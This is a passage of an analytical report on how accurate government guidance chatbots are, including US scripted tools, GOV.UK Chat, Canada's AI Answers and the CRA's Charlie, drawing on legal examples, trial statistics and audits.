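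The IRS has often fought such claims in court, with mixed results. Judges refused the deduction in *Schneider* (1983) and *Link* (1988), and allowed it in *Sherman* (1977) and *Allemeier* (2005). Education does not qualify if it prepares someone for a new trade or business, and whether management is a new trade for a salesperson is open to argument. The judges may have applied the same rule to different facts, but their differing decisions still made an unqualified yes unsafe. The tool did not ask why he wanted the degree.

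*Exceptional Cases* (Cauble, 2025) describes a more basic fault. In its version of the story, the user is a graduate who has just started work at a large company. The tool's answer presents the graduate's education expenses as deductible, then adds further down that employees can no longer deduct them under the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act of 2017.

The car salesperson is presumably an employee too, so that line decides the matter, whatever the courts said in earlier cases. The mixed case law still matters to self-employed people, who can deduct qualifying education. But the example as told is better evidence of a badly ordered answer than of unsettled law. The IRS could fix the answer by having the tool first ask whether the user is an employee.

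### A swimming scholarship

In the third example, the tool's answer is unfavorable to the taxpayer. A university offers a competitive swimmer a scholarship for as long as she is eligible to take part in swim meets, which includes meeting fitness and health requirements. Under the offer letter, she may also have to help with fundraising and promotional events. Her parents use the Interactive Tax Assistant to find out whether the money is taxable. The tool asks how much of the scholarship was "payment for services" required as a condition of receiving it. They choose "All" because they are thinking of the meets and the fundraising, and the tool tells them that the scholarship is taxable.

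In Revenue Ruling 77-263, a formal statement of its position from 1977, the IRS said that an athletic scholarship is not taxable as long as the university does not cancel it when the student cannot take part. Whether her scholarship is taxable therefore depends mainly on what happens to it if she is injured, which the tool's questions did not cover. If her parents follow the answer, she may pay tax that she doesn't owe, and the IRS is unlikely to tell her.

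Blank and Osofsky say only that the family "could have had" grounds for leaving the scholarship out of her income. That caution is sensible because the letter ties the money to her health, and the ruling might not protect her if an injury would end the scholarship.

Cauble notes that the tool's questions often sound ordinary but contain technical legal terms, such as "services" and an "already established" trade or business. The tool asks the user to decide the hardest legal point, then applies a simple rule to the reply. If parents misunderstand "services", the tool's answer still follows correctly from what they entered, so checking its logic would not reveal the misunderstanding.

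### What the agencies measured

In the interviews, officials judged their tools mainly by whether people found them easy to use. Agencies surveyed users, counted them, and tracked how often a tool replied that it did not know and whether it matched each question to the right topic. The immigration service reported success rates for Emma of 93% in English and 90% in Spanish by 2020, and fewer "I don't know" replies. Such measures seldom involve comparing an answer with the law. Emma's answer about the eight-month trip would presumably have counted as a success, since the text was approved, the topic was plausible and the user may well have been satisfied.

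The officials did have evidence for keeping answers short. In usability tests, people read an answer and then asked a question it had already covered. "People don't read and they don't want a lot of content," one official said.

Officials were also confident that the answers were right. One said that "none of the content itself could ever be inaccurate", because the agency had approved all of it. Lawsky suggests in *The Automated Legal Guidance Effect* that officials trust the answers because the tools reuse pieces of agency guidance that the officials already trust. This is close to checking whether an answer matches its source (groundedness) instead of whether it is accurate, and it would also miss a true statement given to someone it doesn't apply to.

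The process for approving these tools had weaknesses. In *Automating Federal Agencies*, Blank and Osofsky write that agency lawyers were often unsure how the tools produced guidance. The people responsible for the tools tended to have technical or project-management backgrounds, and Blank and Osofsky could not always tell who was supposed to watch for changes in the law. UNC School of Law reports that typically only two or three staff build and maintain a tool that millions use.

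Some officials thought that because the tools offered only information, people did not rely on the answers at all. Hickman, in *The Promise and Pitfalls of Point-and-Click Government*, calls agencies "willfully blind" on this point. Whether the law protects people who do rely on an answer is a separate question.

Ten interviews are too few to show how common these attitudes were across government, and they took place before the public release of ChatGPT. Agencies had also paid some attention to accuracy. The IRS concluded that the staff version of its tax tool, introduced in 2008, made telephone answers faster, more accurate and more consistent than when staff relied on printed publications.

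### How far the examples go

None of this research gives an error rate. Blank and Osofsky present their cases as examples, and they were looking for questions on which simple answers might fail. They also describe a question that the tax tool handled well. A single mother who asked in April 2020 when her tax return was due would have learned that the deadline had moved to 15 July because of the pandemic. Nobody knows how many of the tool's millions of visitors ask questions as easy as hers. At a book event in 2025, Osofsky said that such systems get answers wrong "a fair number of times". UNC School of Law's report of the event mentions a 10% error rate, but only as a hypothetical.

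In *Reflections on Automated Agencies*, Olson, the IRS's internal advocate for taxpayers from 2001 to 2019, describes a related tool, a decision-tree program that helped staff decide whether to cancel a penalty. In a 2010 IRS study, its users reached the wrong decision in 55% of cases but believed they were right every time. The figure can't be applied to the public tools, because these users were staff deciding on penalties, but the study shows that users' confidence is a poor measure of accuracy.

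Olson also explains why errors in unusual cases can last. In 2002 the IRS changed how its software calculated when a child reaches a certain age, and some families with children born on 1 January lost tax benefits as a result. The change affected more than 40,000 returns and complaints soon exposed it, but a mistaken assumption that affects 40 people might never be noticed.

Blank and Osofsky go further and say that departures from the law are "inherent" in automated guidance, because a simple answer cannot match complicated law. Their own examples only partly support this. Another sentence would have warned the traveller about citizenship, and one more question would have covered the scholarship's cancellation terms. But staff have to think of each addition beforehand, and an answer that mentioned every possible consequence of a long trip would be too long to read. Cauble suggests that the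 IRS reconsider whether the tool should cover questions that depend on fine legal distinctions.

Comparing the tools with a good lawyer also holds them to a standard of help that few users could otherwise get. In 2021 the IRS's telephone staff answered only 11% of calls. Paying a professional does not guarantee a correct claim either. Cauble cites a study of 3,457 returns from 1999 that claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, the payment to low earners that featured in the letter experiments. The IRS adjusted the credit on 51% of the returns that people prepared themselves, 45% of those prepared by accountants and attorneys, and 72% of those prepared by enrolled agents, another class of tax professional. The professionals may have had harder cases.

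Web pages simplify too, but a chatbot also determines which parts of an agency's guidance each person sees. Cauble tested how this affects people's conclusions with a story about a man with breathing difficulties who leaves a smoky city on his doctor's advice and wonders whether his travel is a deductible medical expense. Of 176 people who read the relevant passage of an IRS publication, 77% concluded that the travel was not deductible, compared with 53% of 174 others who worked through the Interactive Tax Assistant's questions.

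The publication states in one place that a trip for general improvement of health does not count, even on a doctor's advice. The tool mentions doctor's advice only to people who have already said the trip was primarily for medical care. The law on this man's case is uncertain, so the survey doesn't show which group was right. Cauble found significant differences in all four situations tested, and thinks the better format depends on the case. Leaving out a relevant exception misleads people, and including an irrelevant one can too. Still, officials cannot assume that a tool built from their publications will give people the same understanding as the publications.

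### What a generative chatbot changes

In a 2025 online symposium on the book, Zelenak's *The Brave New World of Automated Agency Guidance* called the chances of a US federal agency offering the public a generative chatbot "practically nil", given the technology of the time. An absurd answer about tax would embarrass the IRS far more than it would OpenAI. The British government took that risk a year later with GOV.UK Chat.

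Zelenak also showed what agencies were giving up. The Interactive Tax Assistant did not cover a common question, whether someone who earns money selling magazine subscriptions should receive a form reporting the income. The free version of ChatGPT gave the correct threshold, then $600. In their reply, *How Should the Government's Automated Legal Guidance Evolve?*, Blank and Osofsky warned that people use such systems "at their peril". They cited a 2025 article in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* which found that even legal research tools using retrieval-augmented generation often invented material. The general-purpose chatbot in that study was GPT-4, which newer models have long surpassed, so the study is weak evidence of how often a current system would invent material.

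A current model could avoid all three faults described above. The traveller could mention that she hopes to become a citizen, or the chatbot could ask. It could find out whether the MBA student is an employee before discussing deductions. The swimmer's parents could paste in the whole offer letter, and the chatbot could pick out the health condition and ask what happens after an injury. This would ease a problem that Cauble identifies with the tax tool, whose users can disclose only the facts it asks for. Taxpayers who pay the IRS for a formal ruling, by contrast, must set out all the relevant facts.

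Whether a government chatbot would do this depends on its sources and instructions. The warning about long absences was already on an immigration page, so a good search could find it. The rule about cancelled scholarships is in a revenue ruling. If the agency limits the chatbot to plain-language pages that omit the rule, an answer based only on those pages will omit it too. Adding rulings and court decisions to the sources would help, but the chatbot would then have to interpret the law in ways that no official had approved. A chatbot that must not give advice, such as GOV.UK Chat, could state the rule but not apply it to the swimmer's letter. And if the agency limits answers to two sentences, the chatbot will have to leave things out, as Emma's writers did.

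Scripted tools are also more predictable. As Cauble notes, the IRS can foresee every combination of replies in its decision tree and the answer each one produces. It cannot do that for a generative chatbot, which might call a scholarship taxable for one family and exempt for another with the same letter, perhaps because the families phrased the question differently. The IRS built its staff tool in 2008 because employees were giving taxpayers inconsistent answers. An official who finds a mistake in a script can correct that line, but a mistake in a generated answer is harder to trace and may not appear the next time someone asks.

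Lawsky expects conversational tools to make people overconfident. People don't assume a publication is addressed to them personally, but they readily believe that a program replying in everyday language understands their situation. That belief is mostly false for a scripted tool. A generative chatbot may have taken the user's facts into account, which makes it harder for the user to tell when it has missed one.

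The Administrative Conference of the United States (2022), an independent federal agency that recommends improvements to official procedures, commissioned the wider study and adopted 20 recommendations based on it. They include explaining the limits of an answer when the law is unsettled and giving access to the underlying legal materials, as *Redesigning Automated Legal Guidance* in The Regulatory Review describes. A generative chatbot can do both more easily than a scripted one can. Blank and Osofsky also want agencies to evaluate the substance of the answers with lawyers' help. For a generative chatbot, that would mean asking questions like the swimmer's many times in different words and having the replies graded by someone who knows the ruling.

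Wallace, in *Democratizing to Protect Against Government “Slop”*, would prefer to give generative AI to staff to use when helping callers. That would put a person between the model and the public, but that person has to know enough to notice its mistakes. Staff using the IRS's penalty program could override it if they thought it was wrong. According to Olson, the IRS had extended the program to telephone staff without training them in the underlying law, so they lacked the knowledge to recognise when to override it.

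## Governments' own trials: GOV.UK Chat and Canada's AI Answers

Before opening GOV.UK Chat and AI Answers more widely, the British and Canadian teams had thousands of people ask real questions and had specialists mark samples of the answers, much as Blank and Osofsky recommend. The British team reports 90% accuracy and the Canadian team 96.7%. The teams marked by different rules, so the higher Canadian figure doesn't show that AI Answers is the better chatbot.

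### The British pilots

The Government Digital Service (GDS) built its first prototype of GOV.UK Chat in July 2023 and tested it with hundreds of invited users later that year. Nearly 70% found the answers useful and just under 65% were satisfied, according to GDS's *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024), but the answers were not accurate enough for a site like GOV.UK.

GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes the two public pilots that followed. The web pilot began in late 2024 with people who use GOV.UK to run a business, and 10,136 users asked 23,838 questions. In the later app pilot, 641 people with a test version of the GOV.UK iPhone app asked 2,670 questions in four weeks.

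For the web pilot, researchers marked 1,084 answers, analysed 576 survey responses, gave 99 people five timed tasks each and asked 15 people to keep a diary for a week. The app pilot was smaller and focused on parts of the chatbot that had changed. Researchers reviewed the answers to 1,338 questions within the chatbot's remit, observed 12 users and collected 45 survey responses.

Some web users got no answer because the chatbot couldn't interpret their question with confidence, so the team had it ask clarifying questions. Others wanted to talk to an adviser who could see their records, which GOV.UK Chat does not offer. People also tried 508 times to trick it into giving an inappropriate or harmful reply, and GDS says the filters stopped every attempt.

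GOV.UK Chat took 10.7 seconds on average to answer. In a test with 144 people, satisfaction rose when the team simulated faster answers. Commercial chatbots seem quicker partly because they show the first words while the model is still writing the rest. GDS is considering this, but it would have to redesign some of its safety filters, since one checks the draft before the user sees it.

### What GDS counts as accurate

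The Government Digital Service judges each version of GOV.UK Chat by six criteria:

- groundedness: the answer sticks to the retrieved passages
- relevance and answer rate: the chatbot addresses the question, and handles questions outside its remit correctly
- factual accuracy: every fact agrees with GOV.UK
- factual completeness: the answer includes all the necessary details
- reliability: performance and answers are consistent
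- reputational safety: the risk of inappropriate or inaccurate content is low

The published accuracy score combines several of these. Assessors rate an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published GOV.UK content, so an incomplete answer counts as inaccurate even if every sentence in it is true. GDS says the failures are often answers that deal with only some aspects of a question.

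This rule is strict but sensible. Emma's reply about the eight-month trip was accurate but left out the effect on citizenship, so it would probably have failed under the British rule. However, GDS has not published how many of its failed answers were incomplete and how many were wrong. The difference matters because omitting the processing time for a licence is a much smaller problem than giving the wrong fee.

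By this measure, accuracy rose from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90% across all topics. GDS credits its data scientists and improvements in the underlying models, which now come from Anthropic. GDS gives no separate scores for tax, benefits or visas, so someone with a tax question can't tell whether the 90% figure holds for tax answers. A tax charity has since tested the chatbot on tax questions.

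### A hundred questions

GOV.UK Chat answers 88% of the questions within its remit, and its accuracy score does not cover the ones it leaves unanswered.

Out of 100 such questions, 88 get an answer and 12 do not. If the 90% applies to the answered questions, about 79 of the 88 answers are accurate and 9 are inaccurate or incomplete.

GDS does not say that the 90% covers only answered questions. It probably does, because a chatbot that answers only 88 of 100 questions cannot answer 90 of them accurately, unless assessors gave it credit for declining to answer. The calculation also assumes that both percentages describe a similar mix of questions.

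The 12 people without an answer at least know to look elsewhere, while the 9 with a bad one may not. The Government Digital Service accepts that a partial answer, or none, is better than a misleading one. It plans to raise the answer rate, and whether that helps depends on how well the chatbot handles the questions it now declines. If it answered all 12 and got half of them right, 85 people would have an accurate answer instead of 79, but 15 would have a bad one instead of 9.

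### A survey of 45 people

GDS also reports that 73% of app users in a follow-up survey found GOV.UK Chat useful and 64% were satisfied with it. These percentages almost certainly come from 45 responses. GDS doesn't give the number of respondents beside them, but the only survey it lists for the app pilot had 45 responses and asked about usefulness and satisfaction. That sample size fits the percentages, since 33 out of 45 is 73.3% and 29 out of 45 is 64.4%.

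With only 45 responses, the true share of users who found the chatbot useful could plausibly be from 59% to 84%, and the share who were satisfied from 50% to 77%, even if the respondents were a random sample. They probably were not, because only about 7% of the pilot's users responded, and people who fill in a survey may differ from those who don't.

Both percentages are close to those from the 2023 test, even though GDS had judged that prototype not accurate enough. The respondents were different people, and they may have expected more by the time of the app pilot. Still, the surveys give no sign that users noticed the improvement in accuracy. Most people who ask about a rule don't already know it, so they can judge an answer's clarity and speed more easily than its accuracy.

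### How AI Answers differs

AI Answers began as a demonstration that one person built on a Friday afternoon, according to BetaKit's *The feds get 4,000 website complaints a day*. It has to cover about 10 million federal web pages, and it downloads fresh copies of pages for each question. *Inside Ottawa's cautious experiment with an AI-powered digital help desk* quotes Michael Karlin of the Canadian Digital Service explaining that, for a site that large and changeable, a stored collection would "require a number of people to constantly curate the data".

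Karlin uses "retrieval-augmented generation" only for systems with a stored collection, and calls AI Answers "agent-based" because the model finds and opens pages itself. AI Answers still counts as retrieval-augmented generation in the broader sense. Downloading pages live does not help if a page is out of date.

The Canada.ca Experience Office leads the project, and its team keeps exchanges short by aiming for answers of no more than four sentences and limiting users to three questions per conversation. The office's *Canada.ca AI Answers wasn't built in a day* (2026) explains that in testing, long questions and conversations made the model rely more on its training data and less on government pages. The team also cut the maximum question length from 400 to 260 characters. That leaves room for two or three sentences, so the swimmer's parents in the scholarship example could not paste in the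 university's offer letter.

In early tests, answers in French were less accurate than those in English, and the model sometimes invented French web addresses by translating the English ones. The system now translates a French question into English, writes the answer in English, then translates it into French and links to the French page. In the latest trial with published results, accuracy was 96.9% in English and 96.1% in French.

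The two chatbots differ most in how much staff can steer them. Canadian departments can supply instructions for particular situations, and the system can draw on earlier answers that experts have approved. When the government published its budget in November 2025, the team added instructions for budget questions within the hour and adjusted the links as pages went live. The team reports that every public question about the budget got a clear and accurate answer, but it does not say how many there were.

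The Government Digital Service says GOV.UK Chat covers too many subjects for this kind of fix, aimed at single queries, so every change must work across the whole service. The Canadian approach should correct common mistakes faster, but the extra instructions are another text that someone has to update when a rule changes, much like the answers in a scripted chatbot.

### Three Canadian trials

The Canada.ca Experience Office has published results from three trials. In each, a banner on certain pages of Canada.ca invited visitors to try AI Answers.

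| | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | June–July 2025 | October–November 2025 | December 2025–January 2026 |
| Pages with an invitation | Sign-in page, in both languages | 12 | 112 |
| Questions asked | 1,763 | 2,866 | 3,222 |
| Answers marked | 800 or about 230 | 994 | 1,155 |
| Accuracy | 94% | 95% | 96.7% |
| Fully correct and useful | 66% | 80.5% | No figure given |
| Positive feedback | 88% | 77% | 65% |

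Experts from the departments responsible for each subject did most of the marking. *Sentence by sentence*, by Lisa Fast, who designed the system, explains that they score each sentence separately, along with the link. They mark this closely because one wrong sentence in an otherwise correct answer can make someone lose a benefit or spoil an application.

The software then applies the experts' scores to similar later answers, which it finds using the same kind of numerical comparison as GOV.UK Chat's searches. This saves experts from marking the same reply repeatedly, but two answers can be nearly identical and still differ in the one word or figure that matters. In the heating-grant example, "income before tax" and "income after tax" would look very similar. A score can also become outdated if the rule has changed since the expert gave it.

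But automatic marking had little effect on the published accuracy. It accounted for 174 of the 1,155 marks in the third trial, and experts gave the other 981. An accuracy of 96.7% means about 38 answers had errors. Even if experts marked all 38, the accuracy among expert-marked answers would be about 96.1%.

The first trial's sample size is less clear. The Experience Office says in one place that experts marked 800 answers, a figure also given in the Canadian Digital Service's *AI Answers*. Elsewhere it says they marked 13% of the questions, or about 230. It also says experts marked 30% of the 7,851 questions across all three trials, which matches the smaller number, since with 800 the total would be 38%.

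Whichever number is right, the rise from 94% to 95% is too small to distinguish from chance. The further rise to 96.7% is borderline, and by then the questions came from different pages. The share of answers that experts judged fully correct and useful, which the team calls "golden", is better evidence of improvement. It rose from 66% to 80.5% between the first two trials.

In the second trial, 95% of answers had no error but only 80.5% were fully correct and useful, so roughly one answer in seven counted towards the headline accuracy figure despite some shortcoming. In the third trial, markers' most common complaint about answers rated "needs improvement" was that the link went to a general topic page instead of the exact page the person needed. This can matter a good deal because the service gives only one link.

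### Feedback, clicks and calls

As accuracy rose, the share of user feedback that was positive fell from 88% to 77% and then to 65%. The Canada.ca Experience Office says satisfaction held up despite the move to more complex topics, and harder questions may well explain much of the decline. Users in the third trial came from pages on employment insurance, public service pensions and Indian status, while those in the first came from the sign-in page.

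People may also rate an answer badly because it gave them bad news. Someone who learns that she doesn't qualify for a benefit might press "No" when the page asks whether this was helpful, even if the answer was perfect. Or the answers may have been accurate but unhelpful. The Experience Office doesn't publish how many people gave feedback, or match their ratings with the experts' marks, so it isn't possible to tell which explanation is right.

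The decline is awkward for the team because, under the standard the Government of Canada (2026) has set for such tools, departments should measure success by how many users report that the tool solved their problem and how accurate experts find the answers, not by the number of users. "Was this helpful?" only roughly captures the first measure, but on the published figures AI Answers was becoming more accurate while its helpfulness ratings fell.

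In the first trial, 22% of users who gave feedback also said the chatbot had saved them a phone call or a visit. In the second, 21% of those who had found the answer helpful said so, or about 16% of everyone who gave feedback. People said this moments after reading an answer, and some may have had to call later. The British government makes a larger claim, reported by Trendall, that up to half of the contacts it counts concern queries GOV.UK Chat could deal with. GDS does not list call counts among the methods of either trial.

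Very few visitors to Canada.ca clicked the invitation. The highest click rate was 2.0%, on the contact page (201 of 9,971 visits). A banner at the bottom of that page did 2.5 times as well as one at the top, perhaps because people try the page first. The click rate averaged 0.5% on employment insurance pages and was between 0.03% and 0.04% on pages about flu and measles.

Because few visitors clicked on the chatbot, nearly everyone in these trials was still relying on the pages. The questions also came from an unusual group, probably people who hadn't found what they needed on the page, so the accuracy figures may not hold for the questions that other visitors would ask. The low click rate doesn't mean that the chatbot is unwanted, since most people who open a page about flu vaccines may find what they came for, and many visitors ignore any banner.

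### Why 90% and 96.7% are not comparable

The main obstacle to comparing the two chatbots is the treatment of incomplete answers. GDS counts them as inaccurate. The Canadian results include no rule for them, but the accuracy figure includes answers that were not fully correct and useful, and some of those may be incomplete. If the Canadian experts had applied the British rule to the second trial, accuracy might have been well below 95%. It would not necessarily have fallen to 80.5%, the share of answers in the top category, because a badly chosen link can also keep an answer out of that category. GOV.UK Chat's 90% lies between these two figures, so the two chatbots could be about equally accurate.

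Another difficulty is that GDS publishes an answer rate, but the Canadian results don't include one. AI Answers sometimes replies that government websites have no answer, or asks for more details. Depending on how experts mark such replies, a cautious chatbot could score very well while helping fewer people.

The two services also received different questions. Immigration was the largest subject in the first two Canadian trials, accounting for 42% and 38% of questions. Since the soft launch of GOV.UK Chat, users have asked it most often about tax, driving and transport, and benefits. A question such as "How do I renew my passport?" is easier to answer completely than one about how a pension affects a benefit. Neither team has published scores adjusted for difficulty.

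Finally, the markers may have checked the answers against different standards. GDS checks facts against GOV.UK, so an answer that repeated an error on a page could pass unless a subject expert noticed. The Canadian experts came from the departments responsible for the rules, and they found faults in their own pages. But the Experience Office doesn't say whether an answer that repeated such a fault counted as an error.

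A fair comparison of the two chatbots would use the same questions, markers and marking rules, which is hard because they explain different countries' laws. Each team has instead compared its chatbot with commercial ones. GDS says GOV.UK Chat scores higher on government questions than widely used consumer assistants, but gives no figures. Côté, the AI Answers product manager, says in the Canada School of Public Service video that ChatGPT scored about 56% on a standard set of common questions. He doesn't say which version of ChatGPT the team tested or how it marked the answers, and the developers of AI Answers chose the test.

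### What the trials could not find out

An accuracy figure doesn't measure how much harm the errors did. If the sample from the third Canadian trial was typical, about 106 of the 3,222 answers contained an error. Some may have been trivial, while others may have led someone to miss a deadline. The Canadian Digital Service says expert reviewers of the first trial found no harmful responses, but reviewers can only judge the text. To know whether a wrong answer caused harm, someone would have to find out later whether the user believed it, checked it or acted on it.

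Both services make it hard to follow up with users, for good reasons. AI Answers requires no account and blocks questions that contain personal information, and GOV.UK Chat also filters out personal information. The teams could still ask volunteers for permission to contact them a month later. GDS recruited people for diaries and interviews in its web pilot, but the diaries lasted only a week, and many decisions about tax or benefits take longer.

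The trials also can't show whether a better page would have worked just as well. GDS says GOV.UK Chat offers a faster way to get answers, but its evidence is that users said it saved them time. GDS has not published a comparison of the timed tasks in its 99 usability tests with the same tasks done using ordinary or rewritten pages.

Canada's second trial came close to a proper experiment because it showed the invitation to randomly selected visitors. The team could have compared them with visitors who saw no invitation, but so few people click that the difference would have been tiny. If 2% of invited visitors used the chatbot and half of those avoided a phone call as a result, the share of invited visitors who call would fall by only one percentage point. A better test would randomly send people who click to either the chatbot or a rewritten page on the same subject.

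Neither team presents its chatbot as a reason to stop repairing pages. GDS's *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025) tells departments that the chatbot "can only be as good as the content published on GOV.UK" and that good content design matters more than ever. The Canadian team told federal web managers that AI Answers was not meant to replace the site's search either, according to GCWiki's *April 23, 2025* (2025), a record of their meeting. The trials lasted a few weeks, so they could not test whether departments will keep repairing their pages once the chatbot is handling their questions.

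### Where the two programmes stand

GOV.UK Chat became available to users of the GOV.UK app on 26 March 2026, and the Government Digital Service (GDS) launched it officially on 14 May. In those seven weeks, more than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions. GDS says the chatbot performed as well as in the recent pilot, but it did not publish new accuracy figures. The app runs on an iPhone 8 or later, or a phone with Android 10 or later, according to Computer Weekly.

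In August 2026, GDS's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) still called the chatbot "experimental". New users see three screens that explain what the chatbot covers, warn that AI can make mistakes and describe how GDS uses their conversations. The team's next job was to help people with little experience of AI ask their first question.

GDS has made less progress on a website version than on the app. In March it said it would start testing ways to offer the chatbot across the GOV.UK website later in 2026, but it did not mention this in its August update. In replies that were still on the launch announcement on 4 December, staff said that GOV.UK Chat was available only in the app and that they planned to explore a web version "in the future". GDS is also experimenting with having the chatbot carry out simple transactions and pass people on to a department's staff.

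In November 2025, Karlin told BetaKit that AI Answers might never move from testing to a formal launch. He was worried about the cost, and asked "how much should taxpayers pay for a web navigation service?" A few months later, the Government of Canada's *Guidance for the design of AI help applications on Canada.ca* told departments to expect a launch in the 2026–27 fiscal year, which ends on 31 March 2027. That launch may be limited at first, because Côté described a pilot during the year and a wider release afterwards.

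By July 2026 the team had completed a fourth public trial, according to a conference listing, FWD50's *Build experts into AI. Don't bolt audits on* (2026). The listing reports over 8,000 questions in total. Experts from 15 departments marked at least 30% of the answers, and 76% of feedback was positive. The first three trials had already produced 7,851 questions, so the fourth may have been small. The listing does not give the fourth trial's results separately, and it quotes the same 96.7% accuracy as in the third.

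## Outside audits and tests of tax chatbots

The governments that built GOV.UK Chat and AI Answers also organised the marking of those tools' answers. Outsiders have tested tax chatbots in Canada, the United States and Britain, and were less impressed. None produced a reliable accuracy figure, but they found specific faults. The Canadian auditors also put questions to telephone staff and other AI tools, which raises the issue of what a government chatbot should be better than.

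### Six questions for Charlie

Charlie was the Canada Revenue Agency's scripted chatbot. The government announced it in February 2020, and by 2025 it was on 13 of the agency's web pages, where it answered common questions about taxes and benefits. It had no access to anyone's tax account.

The Office of the Auditor General of Canada, which examines federal departments on Parliament's behalf, published *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025) in October of that year. The report mostly covers how well the agency answers the public by telephone, but Auditor General Karen Hogan's staff also asked Charlie six questions, two each on individual taxes, benefits and business taxes. Charlie answered two of the six correctly, while other AI tools publicly available online answered five correctly. The report doesn't name those tools or reproduce the questions.

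Six questions are too few to measure a chatbot's accuracy well. A 95% interval gives the range of true accuracy rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. For two correct answers out of six, that range is roughly 4% to 78%, and for five out of six, it is 36% to 100%. The two ranges overlap a great deal, and Charlie could have been almost useless or fairly good.

Nardi (2025) reports in *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot* that the agency's own testers once put Charlie's accuracy at 70%. A chatbot with that accuracy would get two or fewer out of six questions right about 7% of the time, so the agency's figure looks doubtful but is still possible.

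Charlie and the other tools were tested on the same six questions, so neither side had an easier test. But their results may have differed on only three of those questions. If the two sides were equally good, all three differences would favour the same side by chance one time in four.

These calculations also assume the auditors drew their questions at random from everything people ask, which they presumably did not. Hogan tells MPs in openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #10 for Public Accounts* that Charlie contained only general information about personal income tax, so it "had a hard time" with business questions. At least two of the six questions were therefore outside what its writers had prepared. If Charlie failed both, it got two of the other four right.

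That explains a low score, but a shopkeeper who asked about business tax still got no useful answer. The auditors didn't say whether Charlie gave a wrong answer or said that it couldn't help.

The auditors' 150 calls to the agency's general telephone lines lasted 50 minutes each on average, mostly spent waiting, or about 125 hours in total. The auditors could have run a longer test of Charlie, with several hundred typed questions, in a fraction of that time.

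### Charlie and the telephone

Between February and May 2025, the auditors made 167 calls, including 17 to a separate line for the northern territories, and asked the agency's staff general tax questions. They also listened to recordings of 153 calls from members of the public. Many of those callers asked about their own accounts, for instance whether the agency had processed an application for child benefit.

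| | Individual taxes | Benefits | Business taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors' calls, general questions: accurate | 17% | 56% | 54% |
| Auditors' calls, general questions: complete | 17% | 33% | 31% |
| Recorded calls, general questions: accurate | 50% | 89% | 80% |
| Recorded calls, account questions: accurate | 93% | 98% | 71% |

The 17% made headlines and made Charlie look good by comparison. According to openparliament.ca's transcript, Hogan told the committee that Charlie's 33% was better than people could expect if they phoned with a general question. Global News' *CRA says AI will help boost call centre accuracy for taxpayers* (2025) also reported that taxpayers were more likely to get an accurate response from the chatbot than from an agent.

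But staff scored well above 33% on benefits and business taxes. Hogan had been more careful on the day the report came out, when the Saskatchewan radio station CJME quoted her as limiting the comparison to personal tax questions. Even that narrower comparison is weak, because Charlie was asked only two such questions and the report doesn't give its score on them. Charlie's six questions were split evenly among the three subjects, and if the staff's results are weighted the same way, their average is 42%, which is higher than Charlie's. The difference means nothing with so few questions, but the audit gives no good reason to think that Charlie was more accurate than the staff.

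The Auditor General's office marked accuracy and completeness separately, so an answer could count as accurate even if it left something out. The Government Digital Service counts an incomplete answer from GOV.UK Chat as inaccurate. Under that rule, the staff could have scored no more than 33% on benefits and 31% on business taxes. The auditors published no completeness score for Charlie, but they said its answers tended to be brief and gave little context.

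Staff did much better on the general questions in the recordings. Real callers may ask easier questions, such as how to contact another part of the agency. Chance may also have played a part, because there were so few of these questions. The office publishes only percentages, which fit 4 correct answers out of 8 on individual taxes, 8 out of 9 on benefits and 8 out of 10 on business taxes.

The government preferred its own figures. In the House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts' *Evidence* (2025), Wayne Long, the secretary of state responsible for the Canada Revenue Agency, says he would "take the 100,000 sample over 167 any day". The larger sample consists of recorded calls that the agency's evaluators review each year. The agency's briefing for its committee appearance, *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025), puts the accuracy of those calls at 94% for 2024–25.

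The auditors' complaint was about how staff answer general questions. A larger sample of the agency's calls would mostly measure something else, since about 80% of them concern the caller's own account, and the auditors agreed that staff usually handle those well. If about 50 of the auditors' calls were on individual taxes, the 95% interval around 17% would run from roughly 9% to 30%, which is bad at either end.

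The agency also marked calls leniently. The auditors rechecked a sample of 51 evaluations. The agency had rated every business-tax call in the sample accurate and complete, but the auditors judged 90% of them accurate and only 50% complete. One evaluator had passed a call after checking a single answer, although the other answers were wrong. A public body that marks its own chatbot could easily be just as lenient.

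Staff may have struggled for a reason that would also affect a chatbot. Once an agent answered, auditors calling the general lines spent 27% of the time on hold while the agent looked something up or transferred the call. Hogan blamed poor tools and a staff appraisal system in which accuracy and completeness made up only 9% of the score. Anatoliy Gruzd, a researcher quoted by Escoto in another CJME report, said the agency should work out why its staff give wrong answers before it relies on AI. If the agency's guidance is scattered or unclear, a chatbot that searches it will have some of the same trouble. The other AI tools' score of five out of six is weak evidence that a good search could find most of the answers.

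### Charlie's cost and its replacement

Charlie has cost just over C$18 million since the 2018–19 fiscal year, according to documents the government gave Parliament in December 2025. Nardi reports that salaries accounted for C$13.67 million and technology consultants for C$3.21 million. People asked Charlie more than 18 million questions over the same period, so each one cost about a dollar, which is cheap if the answer was right. The figures don't show whether the money would otherwise have gone into clearer web pages.

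By then the agency had moved on to a generative chatbot. It launched a trial version in March 2025 with a warning that the information "may not be fully accurate", according to The Hill Times' *From chatbots to translation*. In November it increased the number of source pages from 6,000 to more than 18,000, with more material for businesses. Nardi's article appeared a month later under a headline calling Charlie "new" and "wrong most of the time", but the score of two out of six was for the old scripted version.

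The agency says the generative chatbot was about 90% accurate in tests before its release. It told Parliament that it could not determine precisely how many live answers had been correct without reviewing every transcript. An exact count would require that, but specialists could estimate the accuracy rate, normally to within about two percentage points, by checking a random sample of 1,000 answers. This would be easy for the agency, which already reviews more than 100,000 telephone calls a year.

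There seems to be no published measurement of the chatbot's accuracy in live use. The Canada Revenue Agency's *Update on contact centres for the 2026 tax-filing season* (2026) gives an accuracy of 92% for telephone staff but no figure for the chatbot, which it recommends as a way to avoid the queue. The agency's *Canadians experience improved service delivery and responsiveness from the CRA* (2026) reports that the chatbot received 657,000 questions between 23 February and 30 April. If it was 90% accurate, as in the tests, about 66,000 of those questions got a bad answer.

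### Tax collection chat in the United States

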